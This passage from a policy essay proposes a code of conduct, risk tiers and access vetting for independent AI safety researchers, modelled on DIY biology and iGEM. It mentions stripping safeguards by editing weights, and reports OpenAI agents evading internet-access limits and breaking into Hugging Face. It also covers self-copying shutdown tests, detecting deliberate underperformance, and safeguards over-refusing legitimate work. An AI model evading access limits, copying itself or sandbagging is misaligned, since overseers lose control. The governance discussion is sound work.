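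The shortage of known accidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because the population is small. Suppose that 3,500 people had practised for ten years without a serious accident. By a statistical rule of thumb, we could be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than three divided by the number of person-years, or 3 in 35,000. That rate would still allow a serious accident in the group about every three years. The calculation also assumes that someone would have heard about every accident, and people working alone at home have little reason to report theirs.

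The codes clearly could not reach some activity. Zayner and Traywick injected themselves in public years after 2011, and the movement could do little except disown them. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *DIY biology: a risk in the making* also cites an illegal home laboratory discovered in Las Vegas in 2026 and a growing market in unapproved substances that people inject on the advice of online forums, settings that have no safety officer.

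Self-governance therefore seems to have worked reasonably well inside community labs, where somebody could inspect materials and refuse entry. The surveys provide very little evidence about anyone else, and they cannot separate the effect of the codes from the effects of training, insurance and most members' modest skills. In *The role of codes of conduct in the amateur biology community*, Jefferson (2013) repeats a warning that "hacker ethics" never prevented malicious software. Like Rob Carlson, she expects heavy restrictions to drive amateurs underground. The comparison with malicious software suits AI better than biology, because one person who ignores a code of conduct can copy a model to thousands of others.

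### A draft code for independent AI researchers

Several organisations could host a code of conduct for AI safety researchers. They include AI Village, which brings together people who test AI systems at the hacker conference DEF CON; EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online chat server; and training programmes such as MATS and SPAR. Each could set rules for its own participants, but researchers who belong to none of these groups would not have agreed to those rules.

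The draft below has seven commitments. Each describes an action, such as naming a reviewer, because an outsider can check actions but not traits such as modesty.

| Commitment | How a breach would come to light | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting, write down the question, the method and the point at which you will stop | A funder or reader asks for the dated plan and there isn't one | Funder |
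| Use only accounts and models that you have permission to use | The developer's logs show a borrowed login or a new account after a ban | Developer |
| Do not test on other people or their systems without their agreement | The person or the system's owner notices and complains | Owner, or the police in serious cases |
| Produce no more dangerous material than the finding requires, and keep it secure | The developer's logs show it on a closed model; on an open-weight model, perhaps nobody finds out unless it leaks | Developer or funder |
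| Before releasing altered weights, have someone outside the project check them | The download page names no reviewer, or the named person denies having done it | Hosting site or funder |
| State on the download page what you changed and which safeguards became weaker | Users test the model and find that the description is wrong | Hosting site |
| Tell the developer about a serious flaw before publishing it | The developer first learns of the flaw from the publication | The code's complaints panel |

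The nurse in Case A could follow this code with a notebook. Her stopping point matters most, because once ten wordings have produced advice about a fatal dose, another hundred would add dangerous text but little knowledge. The programmer in Case B would have to find a reviewer, which is hard for someone who works alone, so the host should keep a list of volunteers. His download page would serve the same purpose as a label in the BUGSS incubator. The code would forbid the tester in Case C from borrowing a friend's vetted account, but it would also give her a written plan to show the developer.

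A code of conduct is weakest for private work on open-weight models. A person who removes a model's safeguards at home and sends the file to a friend breaks at least two commitments, and probably nobody will know. A community biology lab would at least have noticed the materials coming in. Rewording the code cannot fix this, so legislators should not accept a code as a substitute for controls on the most dangerous models.

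A code also needs a penalty. A community lab can bar a member from the building, and the nearest equivalent in AI is withholding grants, free computing, places on training programmes and space on hosting sites. The organisations that control these could agree to ask applicants whether they follow the code, and to hear complaints. The complaints panel should include independent researchers and people with no ties to a developer. Otherwise a company could use the last commitment to punish a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. The code should expire after a year unless its host renews it, because an AI code left unrevised for as long as the biologists' codes would be useless.

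### Where AI researchers could learn the norms

In a community lab, newcomers learn partly by working next to people who notice an unlabelled tube or missing gloves and tell them. An AI researcher at home has nobody nearby to correct them, and a dangerous training run looks much the same on the screen as a harmless one.

Mentors are the closest replacement. A fellow at MATS or a participant in SPAR can ask an experienced person whether to publish a model and watch how that person decides. But few people get a place, and preparing newcomers for more advanced projects takes a long time, according to Canadian lab organisers in *Make your own laboratory*. A short online course, open to everyone and required for a grant, would reach more people. Experienced programmers should take it too, as scientists do at BioCurious, because writing software teaches little about when to withhold a model.

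Developers can build some of the norms into software. A popular fine-tuning program could run a standard safety test before and after training, show the difference, and block uploading of the model until the user has described the changes. Users could delete these steps, and malicious users would. But most people keep the default settings, so the test would reach many who have never heard of the code of conduct.

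An AI version of the biosafety advice service would be useful for the questions that no default can answer. It should start by asking which model the person is using, where it runs, who else has access and what the person plans to release, because the volunteers who advised biologists often lacked this kind of context. It should also promise not to pass routine questions to developers or the police, and state in advance which threats it would report. Paid staff would cost more than volunteers, but a researcher deciding whether to publish a model on Friday can't wait until volunteers have time to meet.

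## Sorting projects by risk as iGEM does

BUGSS reviews only the experiments that its manual doesn't already allow, and its safety officer can inspect them in person. The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM) does something similar for hundreds of student teams around the world, but works mostly from forms. Any scheme for independent AI researchers would also have to judge strangers remotely, so iGEM is the more useful model.

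The competition grew out of a 2003 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students designed DNA to make cells blink (*Meeting report*, 2025). Teams, mostly of undergraduates, plan a project in spring, do the laboratory work in summer and present the results in autumn at an event called the Jamboree. More than 400 teams took part in 2025, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada (2026). The committee that screens the teams dates to 2010, according to Kuiken's *Managing environmental, health and security risks* (2013).

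### How a project moves through the screening

The steps below are those of the 2021 season unless another year is given.

1. Every team files a safety form that describes its project, the risks and the precautions. The first version was due on 25 June, about when most teams begin laboratory work. Professional biosafety reviewers, supplied by a commercial partner, look for hazards that the team has missed.
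2. The team compares its plans with the white list, which names common organisms and parts (stretches of DNA with a known function) that iGEM considers safe. Listed items need no further permission.
3. For anything else, the team sends a short form called a check-in before it acquires the material or starts the activity. It may begin once the safety committee approves by e-mail.
4. Some work is forbidden altogether. iGEM bans releasing modified organisms into the environment and experimenting on people, and iGEM's *Safety Rules* (2018) also rule out organisms in risk groups 3 and 4.
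5. The team's supervisor signs the final version of the form, due on 1 October, to confirm that the team followed the rules.
6. A second company screens the parts in iGEM's registry, the shared collection that later teams draw on.
7. A team that breaks the rules or withholds safety information can be disqualified, and iGEM may report it to its university.

iGEM's current guidance, *Responsible Design*, keeps the form and the sign-off. Teams must update the form as their projects change, until the supervisor submits it before the Jamboree.

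iGEM's *Safety Check-In* (2021) promises most teams an answer within a few days and lets any student send the check-in form at any time. If a team misread the list and started too early, iGEM tells it to e-mail, explain what it has done and check in late. Since the team only has to send an e-mail, students have a reason to admit an honest mistake. Teams with iGEM's approval still need any permission their university or government requires.

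iGEM changes its white list every year but promises not to remove anything during a season (*White List*, 2019), so a team that starts with a permitted organism can finish with it. iGEM can still add rules quickly for new hazards. During the pandemic, it banned coronavirus work that needed level 3 containment and required a check-in for any use of fragments of the virus (*Safety and Security Hub*, 2021).

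Community labs can enter as well. iGEM gave them their own track in 2014, and BUGSS (2025) recruited a high-school team for the 2025 season. Every team must complete the forms, whoever hosts it. iGEM (2017) also makes the supervisor responsible for keeping the project in good standing with the host's biosafety authorities, which a community lab has to provide itself.

### What the screening caught and what it missed

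Strict screening can allow more research, as McNamara, Lightfoot and colleagues (2014) argued in *Designing Safety Policies to Meet Evolving Needs*, which reported on the 2013 screening. An organiser who knows what precautions a team will take can accept a project that would otherwise be too worrying to allow.

Very few projects seem to have needed individual permission. iGEM (2015) counted 12 check-ins on 8 July of that year, when 280 teams had registered. Even if each check-in came from a different team, that is about 4% of teams, though more could have followed later in the summer. iGEM doesn't appear to have published how many check-ins it refused, so an outsider can't tell whether the committee mostly stops projects or mostly improves them.

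A 2018 check-in suggests the second. According to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* (2021), a European team asked to use a group of genes from the bacterium that causes typhoid, which is subject to export controls. The check-in form then named a different *Salmonella*. When the committee asked, the team realised that it wanted the genes from this other *Salmonella*, which was not on the control list. The committee judged the precautions adequate and approved the work.

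The legal position was harder to settle. The genes did the same job in both bacteria, and even Canadian government experts could not say whether the export rules covered the genes from the unlisted bacterium. The students avoided the question by finding a supplier inside the European Union. A list of AI models by name would cause similar trouble, because anyone can rename a model or merge two models into a new one.

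The screening's best-documented failure was in 2016, when it let through a University of Minnesota team's project to build a gene drive in yeast. A gene drive passes a chosen gene to more offspring than normal, so the gene can spread through a whole population. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022) explain in *iGEM and Gene Drives* that iGEM's committee had discussed gene drives in 2015 but thought it had years to write a policy. The students began their project within 11 months of the paper that demonstrated the method in yeast.

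Nothing on the form raised concern, because the screening covered pathogens, invasive species and other familiar dangers, and the team was using yeast. The professional reviewer didn't flag the project. The university's biosafety office didn't require gene drives to be reported and didn't know about the project. iGEM found out when the students arrived to present their results. It still calls the project a near miss, although the students hadn't produced a working drive and had thought about safety, even designing a second drive to reverse the first.

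Committee members drafted a policy at that Jamboree and published it in February 2017. Teams now need a special exception to work on gene drives. To get one, they must describe their precautions in detail and discuss the plan with a scientist who has done such research and with a current or former regulator. Three teams declared gene drive projects in 2017 and three more in 2018, but the committee found that none of the six was building one. iGEM then rewrote its definition of a gene drive to make clear what did not count. No team declared another gene drive project between that revision and the 2022 paper.

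Millett and colleagues acknowledge that the extra work may have put teams off. That hardly matters in a student competition, where teams can choose from plenty of other topics, but it would matter in AI safety, where researchers often need to study dangerous behaviour.

A weakness of expert review is that experts can disagree about the same project. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to judge how easily someone could misuse the results of up to four past iGEM projects each. On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two experts chosen at random agreed on only about 60% of the possible precautions, and the experts' ratings varied as much as the students'.

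When experts disagree this much, the decision on a project can depend on who reviews it. Eight experts considered a project that would use insects to spread a protective virus among crops, and two of them would have stopped it. If a quarter of all experts would stop it, the chance that a random panel of five includes none of them is (3/4)⁵, or about 24%. The study probably exaggerates the disagreement, since its reviewers worked alone, could not question the teams and saw projects chosen for being borderline.

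Agreement among the experts was not reassuring either. They all would have let one team continue its work on helping a fungus evade cockroaches' immune systems, and they gave that project the lowest risk ratings of the four. Yet iGEM regards it as a near miss because the same methods might make other pathogens more dangerous. The competition tightened its rules the following year.

### What an AI researcher lacks

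iGEM can enforce its rules because every team wants something from it. A disqualified team loses its chance of a medal after months of work, while good safety work can win an award. An independent AI researcher has no such prize at stake. The grants and free computing that might back a code of conduct could do the same job, but the nurse in Case A has neither and needs neither.

Each iGEM team has a named supervisor who is responsible for it. A MATS mentor could fill this role for a fellow, but the programmer in Case B has nobody to do so. An experienced researcher could sign his plan if the signature meant only "I have read the plan and discussed the risks". Few people would sign if it made them responsible for everything he did afterwards.

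iGEM also has reviewers ready before the projects arrive. The AI field has people with the right knowledge, but many of them work for developers, and an individual has no standing panel to ask. One of the organisations that might host a code of conduct could set one up. It would need money, as iGEM did when it used a grant from Open Philanthropy to expand its safety programme.

The fixed season is the hardest feature to copy. It gives iGEM two natural times to review a project, one before most laboratory work and one after it. AI projects start whenever a new model comes out and may last a weekend or two years, so reviews would have to be tied to stages of the work, with one before any hazardous training or testing and another before the researcher publishes a model.

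Researchers would also need a reason to take part, so the panel could issue a dated approval for them to show to funders, hosting sites and developers. That would help the tester in Case C, who has a plan but no institution to vouch for it.

### Three lists for AI projects

iGEM calls its approach a graduated system, in which the amount of scrutiny rises with the risk. An AI version could use the three lists below.

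| List | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No permission needed | Nothing the researcher plans to release would give an attacker an important new ability, and a leak would do little damage | Probing a public model from one's own account; studying the inside of an open-weight model; fine-tuning in private on data without hazardous technical content; publishing an altered version of an older model that passes a standard safety test |
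| Short review first | A release, leak or accident could add a real danger, but precautions can make it small | Publishing an altered version of a recent, highly capable model, or any model whose safeguards became weaker; training on hazardous technical material; testing a restricted model; running agents that try to copy themselves |
| Off limits | One mistake could cause severe harm that no precaution available to an individual would contain, or the law forbids the work | Publishing a model trained to help people make weapons of mass destruction; attacking live systems without the owner's consent; releasing a self-copying agent on the internet; generating sexual images of children |

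A reasonable starting definition of an "older" model is one whose original weights have been public for at least six months, because modified copies will usually be in circulation by then. The panel should be able to make exceptions for a model that remains unusually dangerous.

The gene drive case is a good reason to define the entries by effect. A rule against "fine-tuning on harmful data" would miss someone who switches off a model's refusals by editing its weights directly. It might also miss fine-tuning on insecure code, which made GPT-4o hostile on unrelated subjects, because faulty programs don't look like training in hostility. The standard test should therefore put the same questions to the model before and after the change, including questions unrelated to the training. If the altered model gives noticeably more dangerous answers, the work needs a review before publication.

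Definitions based on effects can confuse people, as happened with iGEM's six mistaken declarations. Each entry should include examples of what it covers and what it doesn't. For instance, "weakened safeguards" should exclude a model that has only become more willing to discuss crime in a novel.

The three cases are fairly easy to sort. The nurse in Case A can test a public chatbot and record its answers without permission, and the programmer in Case B can train his model at home on bad advice without permission too. He can also publish the model without review if the original is more than six months old and the test shows that training did not weaken its safeguards outside the narrow subject he trained it on. Otherwise he sends in a short form with the test results, the original model's name and his reason for releasing the weights. The panel might suggest that he publish the training data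 and results but give the weights only to people who want to check them.

Case C needs a review because a model with strong hacking abilities could do serious damage if her test went wrong. The panel would look at what she plans to attack, where the model will run and when she will stop. The developer would still have to check who she is.

Two harder cases show where the lists need judgement.

In **Case D**, a biology graduate is studying a model whose developer removed virology papers from its training data. She wants to train it, using only published papers, to find out how quickly the missing knowledge comes back. She would publish only a graph. But if the experiment succeeds, her laptop will hold a model with the ability the developer tried to leave out, and somebody could steal it, so she needs a review before training. A reviewer should first ask whether a harmless subject would do.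 She could remove a branch of geology from a small model's training data and then try to restore it, which would answer much of the question without the hazard. She would not be allowed to publish the virology model.

**Case E** is a hobbyist who wants to see whether an agent will copy itself to another computer when he says he is about to shut it down. The experiment is off limits if the agent can reach the internet, but needs only a review if it runs on two computers with no outside connection. The reviewer shouldn't accept a software setting as proof of isolation, since OpenAI's agents got around limits on their internet access during the company's own tests. The hobbyist should disconnect the cable and remove the wireless card. This rule would exclude some careful people who can't afford their own machines and have to rent computers in a data centre, where they can't do this.

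### How many reviewers it would take

There is no count of independent AI researchers, so any estimate of the reviewing work depends on assumptions. Suppose 2,000 people use the scheme and each starts three projects a year, or 6,000 in total. Two reviewers spend an hour and a half each on every project that needs a review. One review in ten is difficult enough to go to a panel of five, who spend two more hours each. A full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

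| Share of projects needing review | Reviews per year | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, close to iGEM's count in July 2015 | 240 | 960 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 600 | 2,400 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 1,500 | 6,000 | 3.8 |
| 100%, with no white list | 6,000 | 24,000 | 15 |

The 10% row is probably the best guess for a new scheme, because nobody has yet agreed on a list of harmless AI work and cautious people will ask about borderline projects. At $100 an hour, reviews would cost $240,000 a year plus administration, which a single large funder could afford. The list of permitted work saves most of the money, so the host should spend time getting it right before hiring more reviewers.

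Requests would probably exceed the average in the weeks after a major model release, when reviewers know least about the new model. Finding enough qualified reviewers could be harder than paying them. Gillum, a biosafety professional, says that reviewing iGEM forms is increasingly complex and that the competition needs more specialists. Millett and colleagues also warn that review by individual experts can't keep up as a field grows, and that relying on one or two people is risky because they may be wrong.

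Greene and colleagues suggest that less experienced reviewers might do the first sorting, though they want more research before anyone relies on this. A trained assistant could handle questions that don't need an expert, such as whether a form is complete and whether the model is on the list, and pass on the rest. The panel should promise a first answer within a week. If it misses the deadline, the case should go to a senior reviewer and not count as approved, since a late decision delays the programmer by a few days, while a mistaken release may be permanent.

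### Objections to the lists

**The lists will go out of date faster than iGEM's.** An annual revision was too slow even for gene drives, and open-weight models improve within months. The six-month rule helps because the set of models it covers changes automatically as models age. The host should also review the lists every quarter and after each major release. It can't promise, as iGEM does, to remove nothing during a season, because it may suddenly discover that a permitted model is dangerous. But it could promise not to penalise anyone for work that was permitted when they did it.

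Outsiders can help find the gaps. In 2017, students from the University of Lethbridge disguised DNA sequences by changing the genetic code and asked five DNA suppliers to screen them. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* reports that none of the companies recognised the sequences, and that the students then worked with the industry to improve its screening. The host of an AI scheme should similarly invite researchers to build harmless models that cheat its standard safety test.

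Reviewers will very likely become gatekeepers at times, because experts disagree so much that a refusal may depend on who read the form. Reviewers who work for AI developers might also be tempted to delay work that could embarrass their company. They should advise on technical questions but not vote on projects involving their employer's models.

Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers write down exactly what harm they fear and how it would happen, and that each member of a panel record an opinion before the discussion starts. A researcher could then answer a specific objection, or appeal to different reviewers. The panel should judge only the danger, not whether the question is interesting, and should publish anonymised decisions. Once it has approved the same kind of project ten times without trouble, it should add that kind to the list of permitted work.

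**The most serious objection is that reckless people will never apply**, and the scheme can answer only part of it. The Minnesota students were not reckless. They filed the form, but neither they nor the people who read it recognised that the project needed special attention. Clear lists and a standard test would help people like them, who are probably far more common in AI than people who want to cause harm.

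iGEM also looks for work that teams fail to declare. Its reviewers read the website on which each team must document its project, and the judges see the results at the Jamboree. Nobody can inspect an AI researcher's computer in this way, so the best place to look is the hosting site. Hugging Face, for example, could ask anyone who uploads an altered version of a recent, highly capable model for a test result or an approval number. A person determined to avoid the question could still share the file elsewhere, and for that person only the criminal law and the developer's decision about releasing the original weights make any difference.

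## Giving access to people without an institution

A review panel can approve the Case C tester's plan, but only the developer can let her use the model. The developer has to decide which outsiders qualify and how much of the model they may see and change. These decisions are linked because limiting access reduces the damage that someone wrongly admitted can do.

### How deep the access goes

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. It is written mainly for organisations that test models for dangerous abilities before release. Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise such organisations "appropriate" access. The code doesn't define "appropriate", and the three levels are an attempt to do so.

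| Level | What the tester can do | What the tester can learn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send inputs and read outputs, including from versions without safety training or filters; read the model's written reasoning | Obvious dangerous abilities and jailbreaks; whether the model can't do something or merely refuses | At least 20 working days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | All of that, and fine-tune the model, see the probability of each possible next word, and see how the filters respond | What the model could do after further training; how likely a rare answer is; where the filters are weak | At least 20 working days |
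| AL3, "white-box" | All of that, and read and alter the model's internal activity, set the goal of the fine-tuning, and examine the filters directly | Abilities that the outputs don't reveal, including signs that a model is underperforming on purpose | More than 20 working days |

The tester also receives more documents at each level. At AL1 these include the developer's standing instructions to the model and a list of its safety measures, and at AL3 they include the developer's full internal test reports.

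The word probabilities available at AL2 can save testers a great deal of work. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only read outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. With AL2 access, the tester can calculate the chance of that answer in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of its words.

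The nurse in Case A has less than AL1, because she can use only the released product with its filters on. The programmer in Case B has more than AL3 in one respect, because he holds the weights, which AL3 doesn't require a developer to hand over. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. An amateur could therefore examine a downloaded model more deeply than the official evaluators could a closed one, though without the developer's documents.

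Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, partly because they have offered most of its parts before. Testers would work through the developer's servers, so the weights would stay there. Some risk remains because researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a closed model's design. The team relied on public information about what access evaluators get, so private arrangements may differ.

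Twenty working days of access suits a team, but someone with ten spare hours a week could do about 40 hours of work in that time, which is one week for a full-time employee. Developers should therefore give individuals a fixed number of hours to use over several months.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, built a security framework on the same three levels, but added model weights to AL3. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and had support from Google. For each type of access, it rates the risk of theft, tampering, jailbreaks, leaks, stolen logins and accounts that stay open after the work ends.

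Permission to change a model's internals is rated the most dangerous type of access. Sending inputs and reading outputs is rated among the safest overall, but still high-risk for jailbreaks. These ratings are meant to be indicative and cover only closed models.

Their remedies include logins that expire automatically, records of each session, fine-tuning inside a sealed environment and prompt reports of dangerous discoveries. An individual can accept these conditions as easily as a company can. Individuals would have more trouble getting their own security assessed before access begins, since few could arrange this for a home office. A developer could solve this by offering a remote workspace on its own computers, from which the evaluator can't copy files.

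AL1 in such a workspace is a sensible default for someone without an institution. A developer could add fine-tuning or word probabilities if the project needs them and a review panel has approved it. Few individual projects on closed models would justify AL3, because people can do most of that work on open-weight models.

Access also costs money, especially for a test with 30,000 attempts. Developers have begun to subsidise security work. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) committed $10 million in API credits. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers, and asks what the applicant's organisation protects. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source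 software. These programmes fund the search for flaws in other software, but the tester in Case C wants to find flaws in the developer's own safeguards, so she would probably have to look elsewhere for money.

### What DNA sellers ask of their customers

Companies that make DNA to order have vetted strangers for much longer than AI developers have. They compare the ordered sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the buyer is. Sellers ask few questions about an order for a harmless gene, but if the sequence matches a pathogen, they ask about the buyer's work and safety arrangements. The US health department published voluntary guidance on both checks in 2010 and revised it in 2023. Many large sellers also follow a common protocol through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

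A university scientist can answer the seller's questions by pointing to a department, a biosafety officer and a list of publications. Someone without an institution has to offer substitutes, such as a registered business, a record of earlier work or a community lab that will confirm the project, and a home address may count against them.

Nobody appears to have published how often sellers refuse community labs. Without that figure, a regulator can't tell whether customer screening keeps out many honest amateurs.

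Most of the rules on screening synthetic DNA orders are still voluntary or incomplete. In 2024 the White House told people who spend federal research money on synthetic DNA to buy it from sellers that screen orders. The policy doesn't bind a community lab without federal money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of sensitive biological products to check their customers.

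Under the 2023 American guidance, sellers should also look for dangerous sequences as short as 50 letters of genetic code, down from 200, by October 2026. Short sequences are more likely to match a pathogen by chance, so a larger number of honest buyers may have to explain their orders.

AI developers should ask for more proof when the requested access is more dangerous, as DNA sellers do with orders. They can also grant access more readily than DNA sellers can, because they can end a customer's access at any time, while a seller can't take back DNA after shipping it.

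### OpenAI's vetting programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, which lets approved users get answers to some security requests that its models would otherwise refuse. At first, researchers who needed the most permissive models could only express interest in an invitation-only scheme.

In April, OpenAI began to widen the programme to more verified users. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that the company added two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August.

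Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a repair works. Red covers authorised attacks on systems and includes models specialised in hacking. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says some may have Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for that exception.

According to OpenAI, an individual applies as follows:

1. The applicant must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan.
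2. They turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords and codes sent by text message with at least two stronger ways of signing in.
3. At least one of these must be a physical security key, a small device that proves its holder is present. A key stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count.
4. They save recovery keys. Someone who loses these and every sign-in method may never get the account back.
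5. They verify their identity and choose which physical key to use for Daybreak.
6. They wait for a decision. Finishing every step doesn't guarantee approval.

Approved users must turn Daybreak on for each request. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. For individuals, it makes no difference on the more capable GPT-6 Astra or on any GPT-6.1 or 6.2 model, so independent researchers get looser safeguards only on models that OpenAI has already surpassed.

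The physical key is a reasonable defence against account theft, which Hurel and colleagues consider a danger at every level of access. It shows that the same person is signing in, but not that the person is honest. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that such keys may be unavailable in some countries and harder to use for people with limited dexterity or vision. In September, Yubico (2026), which makes the keys, extended its special offer for OpenAI users to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico.

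Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says only that it may expand later. OpenAI sets no deadline for the final decision on an application. Support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an honest person refused because of a blurred photograph may never find out why.

### How Anthropic's programme compares

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access resembles Blue, and Red Team Access resembles Red. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Only organisations can apply for the upper two tiers.

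| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Tier for individuals | Blue | Defense Access |
| What an individual must provide | Identity check and a physical security key | Photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of the work |
| Models | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier ones | The same as for organisations, including Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Time to a decision | No stated deadline | Target of two days |
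| After a refusal | Another attempt, if the system offers one | New application after seven days |

Anthropic's programme is the better of the two for an individual, mainly because it includes the company's strongest models and sets a target time for decisions. Quick decisions seem achievable. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved by the company three hours later. The author thought the approval depended on public work tied to a specific organisation. This was one case in the spring, before Anthropic introduced the tiers.

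The rules for organisations show how crude the distinction between a person and an institution can be. A security firm can support an application for Red Team Access with a recent credit, in the firm's own name, for discovering a software flaw. It must also confirm that it does background checks and controls its own devices. A tester who registers a one-person company and earns one such credit in its name might therefore qualify, while an equally skilled tester without a company can't apply. A small firm without such a credit or another accepted proof needs a business registration at least a year old and at least two certified testers, which rules out someone working alone.

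Anthropic lists general grounds for refusing an organisation, including the nature of its work, doubts about its identity, the legal environment it operates in and the risk that it will pass the capabilities on. These grounds are sensible, but an applicant who gets only the list can't tell which one to address.

Both programmes are designed for security work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, not for testing the developer's own safeguards. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI's programme doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation. Both programmes also leave the company's usage policy in force, so the tester in Case C could pass every check and still break the rules by carrying out her plan.

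### What went wrong in 2026

In August, some individual Blue users lost their access. OpenAI said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed the affected accounts. It wrote "This was our error" and apologised, but told these users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI didn't say how many people had lost access, or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification. It would have been fairer to keep the accounts open for a few weeks while their owners verified again, except where there were signs of misuse.

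OpenAI did delay another requirement, moving the deadline for existing users to set up a physical key from 1 September, the date in an earlier notice, to 1 October.

Both companies warn that their safeguards may still block legitimate work by approved users. In an e-mail to an approved user, Anthropic (2026) explained that some work, such as developing ransomware, remains off limits to everyone in the programme, and offered a form for reporting suspected mistakes. The form is a useful way to appeal, but only people Anthropic has already admitted can use it.

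The US government imposed the largest exclusion. In a letter on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

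Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI had announced hours earlier that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the restriction temporary and said such a process shouldn't become normal. By October, ordinary Anthropic subscribers could use a successor to Fable 5.

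The official reasons were national security and a disagreement over a possible way around the model's safeguards. The security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks that other public models didn't already pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Stamos works for an AI security company, and the government may have had evidence he hadn't seen. Even if the danger was real, nationality was a poor way to sort users. The order excluded British and Canadian researchers with long public records, and if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by citizenship, an American criminal would have kept access.

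In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If developers introduce these checks, foreign researchers without an employer will have to produce another document and will have nobody to negotiate for them.

RUSI's commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what people who are refused access can do about it. It contrasts EU law, which sets out when officials may demand access to a model, with a US executive order of June 2026, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government may see before release.

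Commercial models' safeguards also hindered Hugging Face in an emergency, when it was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face is a well-known company with an obvious reason to ask for help, so an unknown person in the same position could hardly expect better treatment. Developers need a quick way to give access to people who are under attack, because even a two-day review may come too late. If models refuse too much, people may also switch to open-weight models, as Hugging Face's staff did, and no developer can monitor those for misuse.

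### Four ways to vouch for a person

A developer can vet an applicant by their identity, their past work, a sponsor's recommendation or a public body's approval. Each method excludes some honest people and admits some dishonest ones.

| Method | Who is wrongly excluded | Who is wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | People without accepted documents, in unsupported countries or unable to use the required device | Anyone with real papers and bad intentions; users of stolen identities |
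| Track record | Beginners, career changers and people whose earlier work is confidential | Skilled criminals with a respectable public profile |
| Sponsor | People without contacts | Friends of a careless sponsor |
| Public body | Foreigners, critics of the government and anyone who can't wait | People with clean records who later change their minds |

A developer should check the identity of everyone who wants restricted access. A verified name is only weak evidence of good intentions, but the check makes misconduct riskier, because a person who has shown a passport can't easily come back under another name after a ban, and the police know whom to look for.

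A developer deciding whether to give someone access should consider their track record. Someone who has reported flaws responsibly for five years has shown both skill and restraint. The developer should accept work published under a pseudonym if the applicant can prove they control the account that published it, since many security testers publish that way. It shouldn't insist on academic papers or employment. A beginner can build a record by testing open-weight models and reporting what they find.

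Sponsors can help people who have no track record get access. A community biology lab already does this when it confirms a member's project to a DNA seller, and a training programme or non-profit could do the same for an AI researcher. The sponsor should interview the applicant, read the research plan and tell the developer if the arrangement ends. It must not lend the researcher its own account. A sponsor that vouches for too many people who later cause trouble should lose the right to vouch for others.

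This method favours people who live near the right groups or know someone in them. The sponsor should therefore take applications from strangers and publish how many it accepts. It also needs protection from liability for honest mistakes, or it will support only people it already knows.

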